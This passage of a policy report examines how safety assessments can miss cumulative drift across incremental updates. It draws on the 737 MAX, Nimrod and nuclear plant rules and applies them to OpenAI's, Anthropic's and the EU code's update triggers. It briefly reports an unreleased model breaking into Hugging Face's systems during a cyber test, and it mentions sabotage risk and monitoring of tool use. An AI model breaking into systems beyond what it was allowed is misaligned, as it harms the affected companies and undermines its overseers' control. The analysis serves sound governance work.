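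Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the more powerful version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and some safety documents still did not describe the low-speed function. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would reach the old limit in about two seconds and the new one in about nine. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about that test.

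A MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, false sensor readings had repeatedly set off MCAS.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the redesign, while its certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they had not, according to Courthouse News. The panel also described information about MCAS as scattered across documents and among groups that had little contact with each other.

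The MAX is a weaker example of slow drift than its 50-year ancestry suggests. The change to MCAS was one large step, and the House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, puts much of the blame on cost pressure and concealment. The closest parallel with AI updates is that reviewers relied on documents about an early, limited version of MCAS after Boeing had made it much more powerful. A safety case can likewise keep citing tests of a model that the developer has since retrained.

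According to HSToday, when the FAA recertified the MAX in November 2020, it made the findings on design changes itself instead of delegating them to Boeing, and it required a document showing how the changes affected the speed trim system and the safety of the aircraft. A law Congress passed the following month requires the FAA to set milestones during certification at which it checks whether changes to a system have made it novel enough to need closer scrutiny.

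### The Nimrod's safety case

The MAX's reviewers examined changes too narrowly. The British military, by contrast, commissioned a safety case for a whole aircraft, the Nimrod, and it still missed a hazard that had built up over 20 years.

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had touched a very hot pipe. An extract from the official review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* traces the design flaws to three stages:

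- **About 1969:** the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried hot air between engines, so that the crew could restart an engine in flight.
- **About 1979:** its successor company added a cooling pack for the aircraft's equipment, supplied by the same hot-air system.
- **About 1989:** the company made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source of the fuel, although a leaking coupling remained possible. If the fuel came from an overflow, the third modification supplied the fuel and the first two supplied the heat. An engineer who assessed the refuelling system alone could have missed the danger, because the danger depended on a pipe that somebody else had installed years earlier.

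The military introduced safety cases in 2002, and the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's with a team from the Ministry of Defence. A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which was a missed warning, according to the review. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they treated a long run of uneventful releases as evidence that the current version is safe.

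Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the government's decision to accept 80 of 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* summarises that approach. Safety cases should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and the organisation that runs the aircraft should write them itself. These rules make people more likely to read a safety case, but they cannot ensure that whoever writes it will look for hazards between old and new parts.

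### Small changes and ten-year reviews at nuclear plants

Haddon-Cave (2017) presented *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* at a conference on nuclear safety cases. Nuclear plants can run for 40 years or more, and their operators modify them throughout. Many countries combine checks on each change with a periodic review of the whole plant.

The US rule on individual changes, 10 CFR 50.59, works in three steps:

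1. The operator screens the change. If it does not adversely affect anything that the plant's safety report relies on, the operator records the decision and goes ahead.
2. Otherwise, the operator answers eight questions. For instance, would the change make a known accident more than minimally more frequent, or make a new type of accident possible?
3. If the answer to any question is yes, the operator needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval before making the change.

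The operator compares the change with the safety report as updated, which includes earlier changes, so the baseline moves. For one of the eight questions, industry guidance endorsed by the commission limits the damage in an unusual way. It counts a rise in the calculated radiation dose from an accident as minimal only if it uses up no more than 10% of the remaining gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit. After n changes,

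remaining gap = original gap × 0.9ⁿ

Ten changes leave at least 35% of the gap between the dose and the limit, and twenty leave 12%, so the dose can approach the limit but never reach it. The guidance also sets a separate ceiling for each type of accident, which can stop the increase sooner.

The same idea would work for the ten-release example in the theory section, where unsafe answers rose from 2% to 10%. With a limit of 10%, the first update could add 0.8 percentage points, the second 0.72 and the tenth only 0.31. After all ten, at most 7.2% of answers would be unsafe. But the developer would need ever larger tests to show that each increase was small enough.

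A periodic safety review, usually done every ten years, covers the whole nuclear plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide SSG-25 divides the work into 14 subjects, including the design, the actual condition of the equipment, ageing, hazards, procedures and the organisation that runs the plant. The reviewers compare the plant with current standards, so they can find it inadequate even if it is no worse than when it opened. They then combine their findings into an overall judgement that accounts for the cumulative effects of ageing and modifications.

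European Union law requires such a review at least every ten years. In 2021 the French regulator used one to set the improvements that 32 of the country's oldest reactors would need to run beyond 40 years. The United States has no equivalent requirement and relies on continuous oversight and on reviews when operators renew their licences. Scheduling reviews is not enough by itself, since the Nimrod's safety case was also meant to cover the whole aircraft and still failed.

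### Applying these rules to AI models

A fixed ten-year review interval would be far too long for AI. Boeing produced 12 derivatives of the 737 in half a century, while GPT-6 Luna had three documented versions in under six weeks. Feng and colleagues suggested an expert review of medical software every couple of years, but a chatbot would go through dozens of updates in that time. The FDA's method of counting the change since the last full review adapts better, because a developer that makes changes faster reaches the threshold sooner.

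The FAA's distinction between affected and unaffected parts is harder to apply to retraining. Engineers could have traced a path from the Nimrod's fuel to its hot pipe, but nobody can reliably list the behaviours that retraining will affect. A developer who changes the weights therefore has more reason than an aircraft maker to retest the whole system. The distinction is more useful for other updates, such as a new output filter.

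AI developers also have an advantage over the older industries, because they can rerun old versions of a model thousands of times at little risk. Boeing cannot put an older 737 through thousands of real sensor failures, and a surgeon cannot try two hip implants in the same joint to see which lasts longer. The EU code of practice's "safe reference model", which a later section covers, depends on this ability to compare versions. Developers can also withdraw a bad update quickly. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, whereas a patient with a faulty hip implant needs another operation.

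Rerunning an old model shows how it answers, but not what happened to the people who used it. The Australian registry could detect the ASR's failures because it recorded which hip each patient had received. A similar registry for chatbots would need to record which version each person had used. The developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied did not disclose this information.

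## When company safety policies require a new assessment

The FDA tells device makers to consider all their changes since the last clearance. AI developers have written comparable rules for themselves in the frameworks that set their capability thresholds. These rules determine which updates need a new assessment and which can rely on an old one. They differ in how large a change must be to require a new assessment and in what the developer compares the new version with. They deal almost entirely with dangerous capabilities, so a model could become steadily more flattering without triggering a new assessment.

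### Intervals of compute and time

The earliest frameworks set fixed intervals. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about OpenAI's 2023 draft, the company would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the training method, so tripling both raises it ninefold. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind chose a sixfold one in its first framework, from 2024. Both companies also planned new tests after three months of fine-tuning, because post-training can add capability with very little compute.

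If the interval between assessments is wide, a model's capabilities could jump before anyone examines them. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that a model's risks could therefore change within a threefold increase, which would make Anthropic's wider interval potentially unsafe and OpenAI's the wiser choice, if OpenAI could keep to it.

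All three companies have since dropped these intervals. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has none, and its list of twelve key changes does not mention the removal. Google's September 2025 policy called for a further risk assessment when an updated model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. This wording leaves more to judgement than a sixfold increase in effective compute does, but it avoids relying on effective compute, which is a poor measure of what post-training adds.

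### OpenAI's testing scope

Version 2 of the framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Each has a High threshold, at which a model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it also needs them during development. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that an existing safeguards report does not address.

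In principle this is a good defence against cumulative drift, because OpenAI compares the model with a threshold rather than with the previous version. Ten small updates could not carry a model past the threshold unnoticed, as long as someone estimated the remaining distance each time.

The framework gives four examples of deployments it covers: new frontier models, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, major changes in how an existing model is offered, and "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Most of the updates in this report would fall under the last example, if any.

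A trigger based on the word "unexpectedly" can miss gradual change. Suppose OpenAI expects each update to raise some measure of hacking skill by 10%, and each one does. After ten updates, the measure is about 2.6 times its starting value, with no unexpected increase along the way. The general rule about thresholds could still apply, but only if staff looked at the cumulative increase.

The wording is also circular. OpenAI runs its automated capability tests on every deployment that the framework covers. An incremental update is covered if its capability has risen unexpectedly, but OpenAI would normally learn of such a rise from those same tests. It could instead rely on evidence it already collects, such as ordinary benchmark scores, forecasts and reports from employees who use the model. But a model might get much better at troubleshooting laboratory work while its general scores barely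 changed. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies, and it would have only this indirect evidence.

A footnote covers models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model it has judged to be below the High threshold. These models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for quantized and distilled models, which are usually weaker than the original, but developers often fine-tune models to add skills. The footnote also doesn't limit how many successive modifications one finding can cover. If OpenAI fine-tuned model A into B and let the finding for A cover B, it could then fine-tune B into C and let the same finding cover C. OpenAI could close this gap by comparing C with A's measured results.

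The footnote's exemption matters less now than it did in 2025. It does not cover models derived from one treated as High, and in February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. For models derived from a High model, OpenAI has to decide whether the existing safeguards report still applies. It expects most deployments to need few new safeguards. OpenAI also tests more than its policy requires, as its system cards for the smaller Luna models show.

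OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, provides for "lighter-touch model evaluations" at certain points, including the release of an updated model. These evaluations check whether the update needs more safeguards or a revised report. Running them on every update would avoid having to judge beforehand which updates need testing, but OpenAI commits to running them only "from time to time".

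Under the same document, OpenAI decides every six months whether to revise the reports on its most capable models. It does not consider a revision necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one. Measuring change from the last revision suits the problem of drift because it captures the combined effect of many small updates. OpenAI can also skip the revision if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. At the pace of releases in autumn 2026, that exception could apply at almost any time. The new model would get its own report, but customers may keep using the old model.

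### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI explains in version 2 that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, and therefore release them more often. Assessing every release in full would be too slow. It divides its capability tests into scalable evaluations, which are automated, and deep dives, which are slower studies that check whether the automated results are right. The process has four steps:

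1. OpenAI prepares a version of the model that almost never refuses, and gives it the strongest settings and supporting software available.
2. It runs the automated tests and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" that it set in advance.
3. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group.
4. The group concludes that the model has crossed a capability threshold, concludes that it has not, or asks for a deep dive.

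A deep dive may include attacks on the model by human experts, outside consultations or biology laboratory experiments. If no automated score has reached its indicative threshold, the group may decide that nothing more is needed.

The arrangement works only while a given automated score keeps indicating the same practical ability. For example, a deep dive in spring might show that models scoring 70% on a biology quiz can give a novice serious help. By autumn, newer models could be better at planning experiments, so that a score of 65% goes with the same practical ability. Every update that scores 65% would still pass, and the low scores would give nobody a reason to request the deep dive that would reveal the problem. OpenAI describes its deep dives as periodic but sets no interval for them. A safer rule would require one after a fixed number of releases, or after a certain total gain since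 the last one, regardless of the automated scores.

A model can also become more dangerous after its assessment without being updated, because users find better prompts and build better supporting software. OpenAI therefore treats each capability measurement as a lower bound and says it reassesses its evaluations as needed.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows how the two kinds of test can complement each other. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the test could not measure any further improvement, and Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown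 flaws and combined them into complete attacks. OpenAI concluded from the whole investigation that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### A Critical model under the 2025 framework

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update version 2 of the framework before any of its models became Critical. The framework also calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

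On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Shortly before, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was under way. But when OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it justified the coming release under the existing framework and linked to version 2, from April 2025. That version therefore appears to have remained in force when Astra came out two days later, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor since.

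OpenAI did strengthen its safeguards first. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, isolated risky work from the internet and began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI also held back its largest training run until 28 August. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, so whether this amounted to the halt that version 2 calls for depends on how much weight one gives the preliminary finding of 7 August.

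The missing revision matters for Astra's successors. Version 2 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post from 2025, calls this standard "super vague" even for the High level. Without a written standard for the Critical level, the next model's safeguards would most naturally be compared with Astra's. The test could then shift from whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk to whether they are as good as the previous model's, without anyone having decided to change it.

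OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would require OpenAI to make its case during training, and would catch growth in capability between releases, which a rule tied to deployment can miss. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is working on a framework for them.

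### Counting from the last full assessment

Anthropic kept its intervals until February 2026. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- Automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
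- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

If a model met neither condition, Anthropic did not consider further testing necessary, although the official in charge of the policy could still order an assessment.

This is the same kind of trigger as the fourfold rule in the theory section, and it uses the right baseline, since a model released last month does not become the new baseline unless it too has had a comprehensive assessment. The second condition is cruder, but it is useful because a time limit still triggers an assessment when a test is saturated. Anthropic counted months because it had no good measure of what fine-tuning adds. However, a time limit gives a developer that ships ten large updates in six months the same deadline as one that ships a single small update.

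The first version of the policy allowed only three months between assessments. Anthropic extended the interval in October 2024 and gave its reasons in a public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). The short interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The latest round at the time had finished three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These are good reasons for a longer interval, and Anthropic deserves credit for listing its lapses.

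The same revision removed a safety margin. Originally, Anthropic wanted its tests to show that a model was at least a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. With a fourfold interval between assessments, a model that had just passed would still be below the threshold at its next one. Anthropic replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the model. It said the science of evaluations could not yet support a precise buffer, and admitted that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish one. Even if so, without a margin of known size, a fourfold interval no longer guarantees that the next assessment will come in time.

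### Risk Reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced both conditions with a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which deals with a new release, the report covers all of the company's public models together, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks.

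For each type of catastrophe, Anthropic has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. It also has to describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report and how they affect the level of risk. These requirements suit cumulative drift well because a review takes place even if no single release looks important, and its conclusion does not depend on whether the latest model is better or worse than the one before. The closest parallel in older industries is the ten-year review of a nuclear plant, though Anthropic's reviews are much more frequent.

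Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, a Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that staff would not have to incorporate last-minute developments. With six months between reports, a model released just after the cut-off could be out for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it.

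Between Risk Reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic compared the new model with those in the most recent Risk Report. Under version 3.4, it compares the new model with all models whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly, including in system cards.

The new wording saves Anthropic from repeating an analysis it has already published, but it also lets the baseline move between reports. Anthropic does not define "significantly", but suppose it means 25% more capable, and that three models come out after a Risk Report, each 20% better than the last. The second model is 44% better than anything in the report, so the old rule would require an analysis. Under the new rule, if each system card analyses the relevant risks, each model is only 20% better than the last one analysed.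 The third model can then be released without triggering the requirement, even though it is 73% better than anything in the report. The next Risk Report would cover all three models, so the regular schedule limits how long such a gap can last.

The table compares the triggers.

| Policy | New assessment or analysis | Compared with | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | When a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | The threshold | Steady, expected growth, if nobody tracks the total |
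| Anthropic, version 2.2 | After a fourfold gain or six months of fine-tuning | Last fully assessed model | Several large updates within six months, if the tests are saturated |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Every three to six months, and for a significantly more capable release | Models in the latest Risk Report | Gains too small to count as significant, until the next report |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | As in version 3.0 | Every model already analysed in public | A series of small gains, until the next report |

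Outsiders have limited means of checking Anthropic's conclusions. The policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can also request a review. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it judged the risks correctly.

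### The November 2026 pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause on general releases of new advanced models. Such a pause does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally, so the rules for internal models matter more while it lasts.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, if the company determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes this determination, not when staff begin using the model. Risk Reports are still due on their usual schedule.

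Anthropic's policy requires it to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both involving highly capable models. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the other, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Since version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic has said that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

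After a pause, improvements that would have reached the public in several small releases may arrive together in one. That makes the total change easier to see if Anthropic compares the new model with the last one it released, rather than with a recent internal version.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Capability thresholds also involve comparisons with a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons concerns work for which a well-funded team would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Both baselines are fixed, so they do not rise to include the help that people already get from newer models.

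How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, and three successive models raise that chance to 4%, 6% and 8%. Each model adds 2 percentage points compared with what was on the market the day before its release, but the third adds 6 compared with the tools of 2021.

One serious argument for the moving baseline is that a company deciding whether to release the third model can affect only the last 2 points. Meta used similar logic in its 2025 framework, which reserved the highest threshold for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. Once a competitor releases an equally capable model, neither model meets that condition.

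OpenAI and Anthropic combine the two approaches. OpenAI measures capability against a 2021 baseline but may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition limits how far safeguards can fall, but the least careful company still determines that limit for the others. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a comparison with other companies' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

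Fixed baselines become harder to use as they age. To measure help "compared with 2021", a researcher needs a control group that works without AI, which is hard to form now that search engines include AI answers and many participants have learned their subject from chatbots. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is similarly hard to test because nobody can recreate the 2024 baseline with the same researchers. A model meets the threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024.

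A fixed baseline also becomes much less useful once a model has clearly crossed the threshold, because every later model will cross it too and the result no longer shows whether the danger is growing. The developer then needs a higher threshold or a direct comparison between versions. It can also set a limit with no baseline. xAI's 2025 framework, for example, allowed its models to answer at most one in 20 restricted requests. Such a limit stays the same from one model to the next, but its usefulness depends on the quality of the requests used to test it.

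### When the threshold itself changes

A developer can keep its baseline and still lose track of drift if it keeps revising the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed repeatedly:

| Version | Date | A model reaches the threshold when |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | It can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher (lower level) or dramatically accelerate AI progress (higher level) |
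| 3.0 | February 2026 | It could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | As before, but "progress" explicitly means AI capabilities as a whole, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI |

Anthropic says it made the April revision because readers had found the wording of version 3.0 ambiguous. The July revision clarified how the threshold applies if AI tools greatly accelerate research while other factors slow it down. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and AI doubles it back to the old speed, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a constant speed suggests that the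 existing trend will continue. Anthropic concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A drawback of the July definition is that AI's share of the work could grow for years without reaching the threshold by this route, as long as something else held progress back. If that obstacle then disappeared, the accumulated effect would appear all at once. Tracking AI's contribution separately from the overall speed of progress would give earlier warning, even if growth in that contribution did not count as crossing the threshold.

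The February revision is harder to defend, mainly because of its timing. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level of the old threshold, though the company was already struggling to rule that level out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the level. A critic could fairly object that Anthropic removed it as its models approached it.

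In its defence, Anthropic argues that lists of required controls for future models had proved too rigid, and that a company that stops alone may leave the lead to less careful rivals. Version 3.0 also keeps part of the old requirement in another form, as a separate category for models that AI companies rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic commits to reporting regularly on that risk. Models may well enter this category before they could replace a junior researcher. But Anthropic no longer makes the stronger promise to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors do.

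Other revisions are hard to classify as stricter or looser. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The new version is stricter about damage, because it includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19 rather than only damage "far beyond" it. But it also requires that a model take the place of scarce experts, whereas the earlier version required only that it significantly help a team. A model could therefore meet either version of the threshold without meeting the other.

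Zhu's study showed why outsiders should compare the versions of a policy themselves. Anthropic makes this easier than most companies do by publishing marked-up comparisons of some versions, including 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but it lists none for version 3.0, which changed the most. A more useful practice would be to judge current models by both the old and the new threshold at every revision and publish both results. Readers could then tell whether a model was still below the threshold because its abilities had not grown much or because the threshold had changed.

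## What law and the EU code of practice require after an update

OpenAI's "lighter-touch" evaluations and six-monthly reviews match the terms of the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, including after an update. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The code came out in July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a voluntary tool. Following the code does not prove that a developer has complied with the Act.

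The code covers more risks than most company policies do. Every signatory must assess four "systemic" risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, including those to public mental health. A chatbot that became steadily more flattering could therefore fall under the code if its developer judged the possible harm to be large enough.

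### The safety margin and the Model Report

Signatories to the code run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify. A trigger point might be a period of time, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a wider group of users or a new tool. These lighter evaluations need not meet the code's standards for rigorous evaluation. If the results are worrying, the signatory must look more closely or carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. It must also carry out a full assessment before first putting a model on the market.

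The decision on acceptability is an absolute claim. The developer defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and must leave a safety margin (Measure 4.1). The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but the margin has to allow for gains in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and people getting around safeguards.

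Suppose a chatbot starts to give serious help with biological weapons at a score of 70 on a biology test. The developer expects three updates before the next full assessment, each adding 2 points, and thinks the test could be wrong by 3 points. It would need a margin of 9 points (3 × 2 + 3), so it should treat 61 as the limit.

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. For the chatbot, these might be a biology score above 61, a filter that catches less than 95% of harmful answers, or access to web search.

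This duty could be the code's best protection against cumulative drift, depending on how the developer words the conditions. If the chatbot starts at 50 and gains 2 points with each update, the sixth update takes it to 62 and breaks the first condition, even though each gain was small. A condition such as "an update adds more than 5 points" would never apply. It would arguably also fail to meet Measure 7.2, because a developer can easily foresee that a series of smaller gains would undermine the justification too.

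### Deadlines for a new report

Measure 7.6 requires an updated report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". These grounds include a stated condition coming true and a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, for example through further post-training, extra tools or more computing power per answer. An unchanged model can also need an updated report if people start to use it differently, a similar model causes a serious incident or better tests cast doubt on the old results.

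The deadline depends on the reason for the update:

- **Deliberate change to a model on the market:** the developer must finish the new report, and the full assessment behind it, before it releases the change.
- **Other grounds:** the developer should finish within a reasonable time after it learns of them.
- **No particular trigger:** for its most capable models on the market, the developer must provide an updated report at least every six months.

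The developer must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of final internal approval. The developer may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report. The AI Office does not approve updates in advance, so people may be using a new version before any regulator has read about it.

A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will come out in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another. A developer that retrains a model every month could hardly rely on the first exception. It is narrower than the version in OpenAI's framework, which also excuses changes that are not material.

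The code does not say explicitly whether several small changes can add up to a material one, but the best reading is that they can. The test is whether the justification in the current Model Report still holds, so the developer should count every change since that report. Each new report moves the baseline, but the developer must show again that the total risk is acceptable, whereas under 510(k) clearance a medical device only has to match its predecessor.

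The weak point is that the developer is the first to judge whether the justification still holds. If the answer is yes, the developer does not have to send the AI Office anything until the next six-monthly report.

### What counts as a safe reference model

The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models is the part of the code closest to a marginal claim. It works separately for each risk, so an older model could be a suitable comparison for biology but not for hacking. Appendix 2 of the code sets three conditions for the older model, which it calls a "safe reference model":

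1. It went on the market before the code's publication, or it completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the code assumes it only if the developer has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the weights.
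3. Nothing else gives reason to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it does not materially raise the risk.
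3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds to think that the risk has risen.

When the developer compares scores and characteristics, it must add a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information. This margin works in the opposite direction to the one in a drug trial. A less certain result makes it harder for the new model to qualify.

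The benchmark condition covers capability, where a higher score means more danger. Weaker safeguards fall under the last condition, which depends largely on what the developer knows or can foresee. Suppose an update leaves the biology score at 50 but cuts the refusal rate from 98% to 90%. A developer that reran only the biology test would not know about the drop in refusals, though it might have foreseen it, because fine-tuning often weakens refusals.

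### Which duties fall away

A model that qualifies is exempt from four duties:

| Duty | For an ordinary model | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent outside evaluators | Required, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required, including a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
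| Six-monthly report to the AI Office | Required for the most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |

The developer still has to decide that the risks are acceptable, write a Model Report that explains how both models meet the conditions, and update the report after a material change. The exemption mainly removes scrutiny from outside the company.

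If the reference model loses its status, for instance because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete all the steps it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during that time unless its own risks turn out to be unacceptable.

### A chain of three models

Suppose a developer completes the full assessment of model A with outside evaluators, then exempts model B from it because B is similar to A. Can the developer also exempt model C because C is similar to B?

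The code has no express rule on whether B can serve as the reference for C. A model can serve as a reference only if it "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Appendix 2 suggests that B did not, because the developer has to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process for B if A loses its status as a reference. On that reading, C would have to be compared with A.

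A developer could reply that B completed the process as the code required, so C can rely on B. The code lets developers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and a model can complete the process without outside testing if no qualified evaluator is available.

The stricter reading fits the text better, and it also fits the code's instruction to interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. But this reading is an inference, and a developer that relied on B would have a defensible argument.

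The difference matters when small increases add up. Suppose the developer treats 2 points on the biology test as a minor increase:

| Model | Biology score | Increase over previous model | Increase over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | – | – |
| B | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Fifth successor | 60 | 2 | 10 |

The developer could skip outside testing for all five successors under the looser reading, but would have to send C to outside evaluators under the stricter one, because 4 points is more than a minor increase.

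Even under the looser reading, the risk could not grow without limit, because each model still needs its own finding of acceptable risk. The sixth successor, at 62, would exceed the developer's limit of 61. The hip implants with 95 predecessors faced no such limit. But by the sixth successor, there may have been no testing by anyone outside the company since model A, so the limit would depend on the developer's own estimate of where the danger begins.

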